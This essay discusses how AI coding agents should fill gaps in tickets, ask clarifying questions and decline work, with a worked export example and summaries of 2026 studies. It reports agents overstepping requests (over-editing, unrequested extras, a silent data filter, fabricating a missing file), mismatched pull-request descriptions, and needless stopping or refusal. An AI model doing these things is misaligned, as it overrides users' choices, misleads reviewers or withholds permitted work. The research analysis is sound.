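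The usual objection to majoritarian defaults is that the people who draft such general rules don't know enough about particular trades to fill gaps in those trades' contracts well (Schwartz and Scott 2016). A model's sense of what most companies do with exports has the same defect, so a rule from the team's own instruction file is likely to fit better.

A penalty default works when the person who suffers from the gap can also fill it. But if the agent leaves large exports unfinished, the customer suffers, while the product manager, who has the answer, may not hear about the problem until Friday. The agent therefore has to make the unfinished part visible to someone who can decide what to do about it.

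### The smallest change that works

An agent that has to choose for itself has four practical defaults, and the most familiar is to make the smallest change that meets the request. Models often change more than that. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. One function needed a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, mostly to check and clean up the input. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests.

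Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced excess editing by about a third on average and raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. This probably doesn't carry over to whole repositories. Luo and colleagues found that such requests barely helped there, in a study cited by a later Microsoft paper.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) also contains evidence more favorable to agents. It covers 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). Outside test files, it changed only 1.09 times as many lines.

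Goel and colleagues then removed each block of code in turn and reran the task's tests, counting a block as unnecessary if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 14% of the developers'. Of the agents' unnecessary blocks, 89% still changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on some unusual input. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, about a fifth of the blocks were unnecessary for both agents and developers.

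Somebody may want a block of code even if the tests pass without it. When the researchers also compared the program's behavior with the developers' fix, the agents did slightly worse than the developers instead of slightly better, though this comparison naturally favors the developers. They also tried deleting every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests, and about 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

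The fix that changes the fewest lines can also be a bad one. Raising the export limit to ten minutes would change only one number, but it could slow the database again. An agent should look for the change that alters the least behavior outside the request, even if it takes forty lines.

### The option that someone can undo

When two options look equally good, the agent can take the one that is easier to reverse. For instance, it could add a new column at the end of an exported file instead of renaming an old one that customers' programs may read.

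Reverting the code doesn't always reverse its effects. Even if the team restores last week's version in minutes, it can't recall a file that a customer has already sent to an auditor. Keeping changes reversible also adds work. If the agent puts the new export behind a switch and leaves the old one in place, the team has to maintain both versions and may never get around to deleting one.

Caution can also defeat the purpose of the work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this point about telling a robot to minimize its impact. In their example, a worker carrying boxes of medical equipment that patients urgently need should get them across the room even if she breaks a vase. A customer with an audit on Friday may need a change that is hard to reverse, though that is a good reason for a person to decide.

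### No unrequested extras

An agent that notices another problem while it repairs the export should report it in the pull request instead of fixing it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how far agents went beyond what the user had asked for. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one toward a situation where an agent might overstep. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most concerning, the three models tested averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 treated these questions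 as requests for changes about twice as often as the next model. If a team lead comments "Why do exports take so long?" on a ticket, an agent might similarly open a pull request instead of answering.

Some extras, such as tests, are worth having. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A team that wants tests with every change can ask for them in its standing instructions.

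Vendors' instructions can lead an agent to add work the ticket didn't request. OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), written for a Codex mode that carries out well-specified tasks, encourages Codex to think ahead about what else the user might need. One of its examples is an offer to include a debug mode for testing. A developer watching the session may welcome the addition, but a reviewer the next day has more code to read.

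### Written assumptions

In that same mode, when information is missing, Codex should make a sensible assumption instead of asking, continue working, and briefly state the assumption in its final message. If the user doesn't react to a suggestion, Codex should consider it accepted. Contract law usually doesn't treat silence as acceptance, partly because people stay silent for other reasons, such as not having read the message.

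*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that when people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of checking the code independently. Better-structured descriptions may help a little. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests that had them, although those changes may also have been simpler.

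Descriptions can be wrong too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, such as a claimed change that wasn't in the code. Those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. None of these studies measured whether reviewers read stated assumptions or act on them, so the main reason to write them down is that it takes little effort.

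An agent also can't list an assumption it didn't notice making. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their own patches and drop any they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the blocks the models dropped were unnecessary, but the models found only 36% of the unnecessary blocks. A list of assumptions would probably be incomplete in a similar way.

The agent's list of assumptions should be short enough to read and include only choices that change what somebody will experience. Each entry should give the evidence for the choice and name the person who can confirm it. A reviewer can check "Kept rows in date order, as the help page promises" at a glance. "Assumed customers can wait 20 minutes" should go to the product manager, because a reviewer who knows only the code can't tell whether it's true.

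### Two gaps in the export ticket

Suppose the agent must first decide whether it may raise the 30-second limit. In the change history, it finds a message from last year: "Put export limit back to 30 seconds. Ten minutes slowed the database for everyone." It checks that exports still run on the shared database, so the reason still applies. It therefore leaves the limit alone and traces the delay to a query that fetches every record separately. After a fix of about forty lines, an account with two million records exports in 22 seconds. The agent filled this gap correctly without asking because someone had already made the decision and written down why.

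The customer's account is larger, though, and its export still times out. The agent notices that the account page hides closed sub-accounts. It applies the same filter to exports, and the customer's export now finishes in 26 seconds. Every test passes, because none of the test accounts has a closed sub-account. In the pull request, the agent writes, "Assumed exports should leave out closed sub-accounts, to match the account page." The team lead finds this sensible and approves the change.

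On Friday the customer gives her auditor a file missing three years of transactions from a branch she closed. The account page was good evidence of what people want to see on a screen, but not of what belongs in an export. The agent disclosed its one-line filter, but the filter changed the contents of every customer's file when the ticket had asked only for exports to finish. The agent could have submitted only the faster query and noted at the top of the pull request that the largest accounts still time out and that the product manager needs to decide how to deliver their files.

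## When should the agent stop and ask?

The product manager reads the agent's question about large accounts in a note at the top of the finished pull request, after the agent has stopped work. The agent could instead have asked her for a clarification during the session. A clarification is a question from the agent to a person about what the ticket means, together with the answer. It takes somebody's time and can delay the work, so the agent needs a way to judge whether a question is worth asking.

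### A rule for guessing or asking

Suppose the agent has searched the repository and still lacks information it needs. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, and L the expected hours of people's work lost if it is. Guessing then loses p × L hours on average.

Asking costs c hours, counting the other person's time and any delay. With probability q, a usable answer arrives in time and prevents the loss. Otherwise the agent has to guess after all, so its expected loss is c + (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

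q × p × L > c

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether customers with very large accounts can wait for an emailed file. All the numbers here are illustrative. The agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and two questions in three get a usable answer, close to the 68% reply rate on Eclipse and Mozilla. Review catches 80% of wrong guesses, and each of these loses one hour. The rest reach customers and lose 20 hours each. The expected loss from a wrong guess is therefore L = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 hours, and asking saves an expected 2/3 × 0.3 × 4.8 = 0.96 hours. If answering takes the product manager 15 minutes and the wait causes no loss, the agent should ask.

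The other rows below each change one assumption.

| Situation | p | L (hours) | q | Asking is worth | If asking costs 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review catches 80% of wrong guesses | 0.3 | 4.8 | 2/3 | 0.96 hours | Ask |
| Every wrong guess is cheap to reverse | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.2 hours | Guess |
| The answer must come within an hour | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 0.33 hours | Ask, but only just |
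| Review catches 20% of wrong guesses | 0.3 | 16.2 | 2/3 | 3.24 hours | Ask |

The last row resembles the filter for closed sub-accounts, which the team lead approved because nothing in the code showed what an auditor needs. An agent that can ask only a limited number of questions should use them on points the reviewer can't check.

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an old idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out how good its best action would be now. For each question it could ask, it works out how good its best action would be after each possible answer, and averages these values by how likely each answer is. The question's net value is the improvement over acting now, minus a penalty for asking. The improvement is zero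 if every answer would lead to the same action. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. None of these tasks involved code, and the questions had a fixed set of answers, which makes the calculations much easier than they would be for a ticket.

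*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming by looking for questions whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions per task, it did better than three other methods at finding the necessary questions while avoiding needless ones. One of those methods left the decision to the model.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a slightly different formula, the expected loss without clarification minus the cost of clarification. This formula leaves out q, so it gives a question the same value whether the person answers every message or is on holiday.

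### What the rule leaves out

The rule works only if the agent's estimates are reasonable, and often they aren't. If the agent thinks its guess has a 5% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 30%, the question in the first row seems worth less than ten minutes, and the agent carries on without asking.

Knowing when to ask is difficult partly because an agent can be unsure about both what the user wants and its own predictions. Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate these two kinds of uncertainty in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar split. An agent could be almost certain that its filter for closed sub-accounts works and have no idea whether anybody wants it, so it shouldn't treat confidence in the code as confidence about the request.

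Agents don't always act on the doubts they do record, either. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of engineering design, an agent asked 45 questions about briefs that had nothing missing. A new policy let it ask only about items it had marked as assumed, which eliminated those questions. But the agent then didn't ask about the marked items, and three previously correct results became wrong.

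Agents may also misjudge L. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups with vague instructions for deploying and running software, and varied the hints about how much damage a mistake could do. The hints had little effect on what the agents did. A company can compensate by setting some of the values itself. For example, a standing instruction to ask before changing the contents of a customer's file doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the harm.

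The rule also treats each question as if it were the only one. Suppose 30 agents each have one question for the product manager today, each worth 58 minutes and taking 15 to answer. Every question passes the test, but answering them all would take her seven and a half hours. Long before that, c would rise because she was neglecting other work, and q would fall because she had begun to ignore the messages. If somebody adds her answer to the team's standing instructions, however, later agents may not need to ask, and the rule doesn't count that benefit.

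Asking a question delays the work less if the agent can keep working while it waits. The export needs the faster query whatever the product manager decides about delivery, so the agent can write and test it before she answers. If that takes 40 minutes and she replies in 30, the question causes no delay.

Finally, most tickets have more than one gap. Suppose a ticket has four unrelated gaps, the agent has a 70% chance of guessing right on each, and any wrong guess spoils the change. The chance of getting all four right is about 24%. Settling one gap raises it only to 34%, while settling all four raises it to 100%. A message with four short questions can therefore be worth sending even if no single question would be.

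### Whether agents ask

Without encouragement, agents have mostly stayed silent. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vaguer summary that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail. The agents worked in three settings:

- In Full, the agent got the original issue and couldn't ask anything.
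- In Hidden, it got only the summary and couldn't ask anything.
- In Interaction, it got the summary and had to question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the original issue and the locations of the files to change, and when a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

Every model solved significantly more tasks in Interaction than in Hidden, with relative gains of up to 74% (equivalent to going from 20 solved tasks in 100 to about 35). No model matched its Full score. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of it, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The researchers had made asking compulsory in Interaction because the agents otherwise asked nothing on most issues.

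In a second experiment, each agent received either an original issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. An agent that asked about every summary and no original would score 100%, while one that never asked would score 50%. The columns show how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model | May ask if unclear | Should check that nothing is missing | Asking is critical to success |
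|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even at its best, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 18% of the vague issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Under the two stronger instructions, Llama asked about nearly every issue, while DeepSeek asked less often than before. A team that adds "ask if anything is unclear" to its standing instructions should therefore test how its agent responds, and test again when it changes models.

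These six models are now old. The vague issues were also synthetic, and the researchers found that naturally vague ones contained more code snippets, error messages and links. Real tickets may therefore leave the agent with less to ask about, but their gaps may be harder to notice. The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that noticed a gap later got no credit.

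Newer models still had trouble deciding what to ask in April 2026. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took each task and removed or obscured three to five essential details that an agent could neither find nor guess. Given all the details, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models solved roughly two-thirds or more of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, the best solved about one in ten, and none asked about even half of the missing details. The test is severe because missing one detail means failing the task, but the models could ask questions at any time and mostly didn't ask about the right things.

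### How much the answers help

One remedy is to have one agent watch for missing information while another explores and edits the code, as in Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026). On a vague version of SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, this pair solved 69.40% of the tasks, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.20%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised study, the same model solved 54.80% without asking questions and 70.40% with the full issue.

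The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three on each. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, against 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, so not asking on those tasks barely lowered its success rate. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked on 87% of the tasks, averaged almost nine questions, and solved the same share, 69.40%.

With Claude, the pair asked about 210 questions per 100 tasks and solved 14.6 more tasks than the silent agent, or roughly 14 questions for each extra success. If a person takes five minutes to answer each question, each extra solved ticket takes about 70 minutes of answering. That is slightly more than the hour of a senior engineer's time cited in Atlassian's warning about wrong guesses. Even well-placed questions may therefore save barely more time than they take if review catches every mistake, but they are well worth asking if some mistakes would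 reach customers.

Larger jobs leave more to ask about. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request for new software, inspects the supplied files, and questions a simulated client until it decides it is ready. It then builds the software with no further contact, and completes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, the most of nine models, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%.

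In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, only to write the questions. An older open model, Seed OSS 36B, then wrote the code. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Model writing the code | No questions | With questions | Full information | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ask or Assume?* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 94% |
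| *Asking What Matters* | Seed OSS 36B | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| *SWE-Clar* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| *SWE-Clar* | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Asking questions closed most of the gap for repairs to existing code but much less of it for new software. One reason is that the agents in SWE-Clar stopped asking too early. When they decided they were ready, they had typically uncovered between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements in full, depending on the model. Another reason is that agents sometimes misunderstood what the client told them. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements the client had fully explained, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the answers were wrong.

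*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) found that agents also fail to turn some of the answers they get into working code. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent builds a program from a vague product request and can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 drew out more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer of the test cases, 37.2% compared with 38.2%.

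On 50 of the smaller projects, the researchers also varied the limit on questions for one model, GLM-5.1. It passed 22.9% of the cases with a limit of eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. With the highest limit, the model uncovered more requirements, but the user had no answer for a larger share of its questions.

GLM-5.1 improved far more when the researchers put example cases in its workspace as files it could run. Its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it could already have learned the files' contents by asking. This result comes from one model building whole programs, so the gain on an ordinary ticket may be much smaller. Still, it suggests that when the product manager gives an answer such as "20 minutes at most", the agent should write a quick test for it before changing the code.

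### Simulated users who always reply

These experiments simulate people with programs that are always available and reply immediately from a document that already contains the answers. In the rule, q is therefore close to 1 for any sensible question, and the delay is zero.

Questions added 14.6 percentage points in the study by Edwards and Schuster. As a crude estimate, if the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of questions answered, it would be about ten points with two-thirds answered. It would be about three points if only replies within an hour counted and colleagues were as slow to reply as open-source volunteers.

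A real person may also not have decided what they want yet. The simulated user answers from a finished issue or finished software, but the product manager may never have considered how long a customer should wait. She might type "an hour is fine" between meetings and change her mind when she sees the result.

Even a simulated client with the complete requirements makes mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second program checked 4,418 draft replies and sent back 561 for revision. About 300 of those were wrong. The client corrected most of the wrong drafts before the coding agent saw them, but a support worker's replies get no such check.

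Simulated users are less helpful than colleagues in one respect, though. The simulated user in *ICAE-Bench* can reveal only stored facts that match the question, whereas a support worker asked about the file format might add that the customer needs the file for an audit on Friday.

### When to ask

Li and colleagues also let two models keep asking questions while they wrote the code, and both did worse than when they finished their questions first. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents mistook assumptions they had dropped for current requirements.

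But an agent that asks before exploring will miss most of what it needs to know. In one set of database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The successful pair of agents in *Ask or Assume?* asked most of its questions in the early and middle parts of the work, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late.

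These results fit together if the agent explores first and asks before it commits to a design. On the export ticket, it could begin by reproducing the timeout and measuring how long exports take. "What counts as large?" is a poor first question because the support worker probably doesn't know. An hour later, the agent may have found that a faster query fixes every account except the largest few, and can ask what should happen to those. If a new gap turns up after that, asking late is still better than guessing wrong, provided the agent also corrects its plan and tests.

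### Questions people can answer

*Asking What Matters* compares questions that people could probably answer with ones they probably couldn't. GPT-5 classified a question as answerable if the original issue contained the requested information and the vague version didn't. The researchers found four patterns in the answerable questions, and the table applies these patterns to questions for the support worker.

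| Pattern | Hard for her to answer | Easier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence she can share | Which database query is slow? | Can you send the customer's error message? |
| Ask for a precise fact | How large do accounts get? | Which customer's export failed? |
| Ask for a small piece of information | How do customers use exports? | Which file format did she choose? |
| Ask about something she can try or see | Would a background job help? | Does an export of one year finish? |

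CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were answerable, specific to the issue, not already answered in it, and about information that tends to matter. The coding model solved 36.8% of the tasks with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of only 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. When the researchers left out the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% without any questions.

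Even the fully trained model scored only 0.37 for answerability, on a scale where 1 means the original issue answered every question. This measure may be too strict, because real reporters know things they left out of the issue, though they also forget some of what they wrote.

Information about the error had the strongest link with success in this study, well ahead of the expected behavior, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the order could be different. Kim and colleagues found that the expected behavior mattered most, but they never removed the description of the failure. An agent should therefore first make sure it knows what went wrong, then ask what should happen instead.

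Questions about decisions need a different form, one that names specific possibilities. In a good example from *ClarEval* (2026), another test of clarification, a model told to "organize" a list asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. For the export, the agent could ask the product manager whether the few largest accounts should get a link by email or a separate file for each year, and describe what the customer would see in each case.

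The agent might also say which option it prefers, but a busy manager may then just agree. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests showing people a case where different readings of the ticket lead to different results, and asking for their judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation. This takes a little longer but is probably worth it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Whom to ask

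In the benchmarks, one user knows everything, so the agent doesn't have to work out whom to ask. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls this an open question. In a company, a ticket's reporter, assigner and owner may be three different people, and a fourth may have the answer. A reasonable starting rule is to take questions of fact to whoever saw what happened, and decisions to whoever has the authority to make them.

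| Question about the export ticket | Whom to ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which customer's export failed, and in which format? | Support worker, who reported it | She spoke to the customer |
| May the largest files arrive later by email? | Product manager | She decides what customers get |
| May the agent change the shared export module? | The other team | The lead can't give permission for its code |
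| Is a faster query enough for this ticket? | Team lead, who assigned it | He decided what work to start |

If an owner has accepted the work, the agent should ask her the last question instead. When the agent can't tell who should decide something, it can ask the lead to name the person, which usually takes him less time than working out the answer. If a rule assigned the ticket, the agent asks the person responsible for the rule instead of the lead.

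Someone who replies quickly may not be able to settle the question. Suppose the support worker replies in time to 90% of questions but could settle the delivery question only one time in five, because it isn't her decision. Her q is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The product manager replies to half of her messages but can always decide, so her q is 0.5. With the values in the first row of the earlier table, asking the support worker is worth about 16 minutes and asking the product manager is worth about 43.

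The support worker may answer anyway. If she writes "Email is fine", the agent has learned something about the customer, but the company hasn't yet decided to deliver files that way. The agent should include her reply in its question to the product manager.

It helps if the agent asks on the ticket and mentions the right person by name. Others can then correct a wrong answer, and later agents can find the answer. With Copilot, the lead may have to copy the support worker's answer into the pull request, and may shorten it or forget to copy it.

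Along with the question, the agent should say when it needs the answer and what it will do in the meantime. For the export, it could tell the product manager that it will submit the faster query today and leave delivery of the largest files unchanged until she decides. If she doesn't reply, most customers still get their exports sooner, and the agent doesn't treat her silence as permission to send files by email.

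## When should the agent decline or hand a ticket back?

If the product manager hasn't answered the question about large files by the end of the agent's session, the agent has to decline that part of the job, which means returning it undone and saying why. The agent should return some other tickets even if everyone answers promptly, because the request is impossible, mistaken or one the assigner has no authority to make.

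### Grounds for declining

The right response depends on what is wrong with the ticket and who can fix it. Escalating means passing a decision to someone with the authority to make it.

| Ground | Example from the export company | What the agent should do | Who gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready | "Make exports better." | Ask, and hand it back if no answer comes | Reporter for facts, product manager for decisions |
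| Impossible | "Put the full account history in one file of at most 10,000 rows." | Explain the contradiction and suggest what is possible | Product manager |
| Already met | "Speed up the export query," a week after someone did | Confirm this and change nothing | Team lead, who can close it |
| Intended behavior | "Exports leave out deleted contacts." | Leave the code alone and explain why it works that way | Reporter |
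| Beyond the agent's permissions | The fix needs a new setting on the live database | Do the rest and list the missing step | Someone with access |
| Beyond the assigner's authority | The fix needs a change to the other team's module | Do the rest and escalate the change | The other team |
| Two people with authority disagree | Two product managers want different time limits | Do what suits both and escalate the rest | Both managers, then whoever they report to |
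| Harmful or unlawful | "Add customers' full card numbers to the file." | Refuse that part | Team lead and whoever handles privacy |

An agent should be slow to call a task impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks from which researchers had removed tools they considered essential. Each model still completed between 223 and 678 of these supposedly infeasible tasks. The agent should therefore write "The export didn't finish within 30 seconds with any query I tried" rather than "This can't be done", because a colleague may know another way.

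Missing permissions are easy to confuse with missing authority because either can stop the agent at the same file. The lead can arrange access if Copilot can't open a repository that belongs to the lead's own team. But if another team owns the code, more access would only let Copilot make a change that the lead can't approve.

When an agent refuses a harmful request, someone other than the requester should also be told. The company should decide in advance who inside it receives such tickets. This need not involve a regulator, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits OpenAI's models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, with whistleblowing given as an example.

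### Checks before any code is written

A readiness check tests whether a ticket contains enough to start work. Atlassian's "Needs Refinement" rule is a simple example. Augment Code, which sells coding agents, describes a longer process in the documentation for its Ticket Manager. A person delegates a ticket, which in GitHub or Jira means adding a label. Ticket Manager claims the ticket, checks its requirements and posts a status update with a link to its session. If a specification needs approval, a person answers the agent's questions in that session and approves the scope. A separate agent then writes the change, and the team reviews and merges it. The documentation describes how the product is supposed to work, but not how often its checks are right.

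Some human teams use a similar check called a "definition of ready", a list of conditions a ticket should meet before the team commits to it. Typical conditions are that the ticket has acceptance criteria, is small enough to finish in one planning cycle and doesn't depend on unfinished work elsewhere. Teams that use the list well treat it as a reminder to talk before they start.

Agile coaches have long warned that a readiness checklist can become a barrier. Developers refuse to discuss a ticket until every box is filled, and reporters respond by entering anything that will pass. An agent could make this worse because it can reject tickets much faster than a person can. A support worker who gets "Acceptance criteria missing" for the third time will probably type "Export works" and resubmit the ticket.

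A more useful check would stop work only when a gap in the ticket would change the result. It would identify the gap and let the lead overrule the check with a short reply. The team could also count how many rejected tickets later went through unchanged. If most did, the check is wasting people's time.

Checking only the ticket's text also misses requests that are clear and complete but wrong. "Exports leave out deleted contacts. Please include them" would pass most checklists even if the company had promised to remove those contacts. To catch the mistake, the agent has to compare the ticket with the code and the documentation.

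Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IssueLighter*, built an agent for this job. They studied 520 issue reports from three open-source Python projects, excluding duplicates and maintainers' own reports. Maintainers had not accepted the central claim in 257 of them. The researchers found 13 causes, and in 97 cases the user had misunderstood how the software was meant to work. Such users may still need help, and *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) uses thousands of invalid reports about the Brave browser to study how to answer them without changing the code.

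IssueLighter first classifies each report, then follows steps for that type. For a bug, it tries to reproduce the problem in an isolated copy of the project. If it succeeds, it tests the latest version, and if the problem is still there, it checks the code and documentation to see whether the behavior is intended. For a feature request, it checks whether users can already do the same thing another way and whether the idea fits the project. With GPT-5, this took about two minutes and cost about 4.5 cents per report.

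The published rates imply that, in the final test of 442 reports, the agent missed about 14 of the 218 invalid reports and wrongly rejected about 3 of the 224 valid ones. When Ran and colleagues removed the steps and the list of causes, the agent missed 45% of the invalid reports. A team that wants an agent to decline tickets should therefore write down what counts as a reason to decline one.

The results may be worse elsewhere, partly because the researchers drew the 13 causes from the same collection of reports they used for the test. Invalid reports are also probably much rarer among colleagues than among strangers on the internet. If 50 of a company's 1,000 tickets were invalid, the agent would correctly reject about 47 and wrongly reject about 13 at the same error rates. Roughly one rejection in five would then be a mistake, compared with about one in seventy in the test.

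### How well agents recognize a bad ticket

IssueLighter only judges reports, whereas an ordinary coding agent has to notice problems in a report while trying to write a fix, and it does much worse.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fix, so there was nothing left to repair. Not counting changes to tests and documentation, the agents still edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the software running it. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran a similar test with four models, which edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

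An agent may change the code even after recognizing that the bug is gone. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug before fixing it, it recognized in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. The agents apparently needed permission to finish without a patch. Another version of the instructions added, "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." Sonnet then left the code alone in 80.5% of runs, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5% when given only the issue. More thinking time made no significant difference.

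Permission to report that a bug is gone can also make agents more likely to leave a real bug unfixed. The researchers also tested agents on 150 bugs to which a weaker model had applied a fix that didn't work, so the agents should have made changes. Given only the issue text, Sonnet made no changes in 70.7% of runs. With permission to report that the bug was gone, that rose to 81.3%. On bugs nobody had touched, this permission didn't reduce the number of successful repairs.

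The instruction is probably still worth adding. Suppose 20 of a team's tickets describe bugs that are already fixed, and 5 describe bugs that are only partly fixed. At GPT-5.4 mini's rates, the instruction would prevent between five and six needless edits and add about one missed repair.

Agents also overlook missing facts. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted every fact a task required. In 46 trials, agents reported being blocked 17 times, made up the missing file 3 times and carried on in the rest. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. These groups are small, but the difference between models is large enough that a team should test its own agent.

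Agents find contradictory requests even harder to handle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, wrote 263 pairs of tasks for general office and household agents. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act on one and refuse or ask about the other. When that detail made the request contradict itself, the 17 models stopped only 41% of the time on average, although they handled 90% of the consistent versions correctly. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions conflicted.

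A ticket can also contradict the tests used to judge the work. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a program that translates the issue and the disputed test into formal statements and tries to prove that they conflict. In six runs over 349 SWE-bench tasks, it detected 1,301 of 2,094 conflicts (62%). A proof would be an excellent reason to hand back a ticket, but few tickets are precise enough to translate this way.

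The table puts missed cases beside needless refusals where researchers measured both.

| Study and setting | Went ahead wrongly | Stopped wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues, GPT-5 | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Ran and colleagues, Qwen3 | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6, issue only | 35.0% | 70.7% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6, may report no bug | 19.5% | 81.3% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini, issue only | 39.5% | 77.3% |
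| Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini, may report no bug | 11.5% | 93.6% |
| *AgentAbstain*, average of 17 models | 40.9% | At most 19.4% |

The high figures for wrongly stopping come only from half-fixed bugs, which were hard anyway. Sonnet solved 27.3% of them without the faulty fix. The last figure is a maximum because some of those agents failed for other reasons.

There is little evidence on real work tickets. The coding studies use bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and none of these experiments tests whether an agent notices when a team lead asks for something only another team can approve.

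### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. If the task doesn't fit within the limits agreed with the user, the model should tell the user and seek approval, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. It also shouldn't pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". An agent that can't export a large account in one file can therefore suggest yearly files, but shouldn't quietly build them instead.

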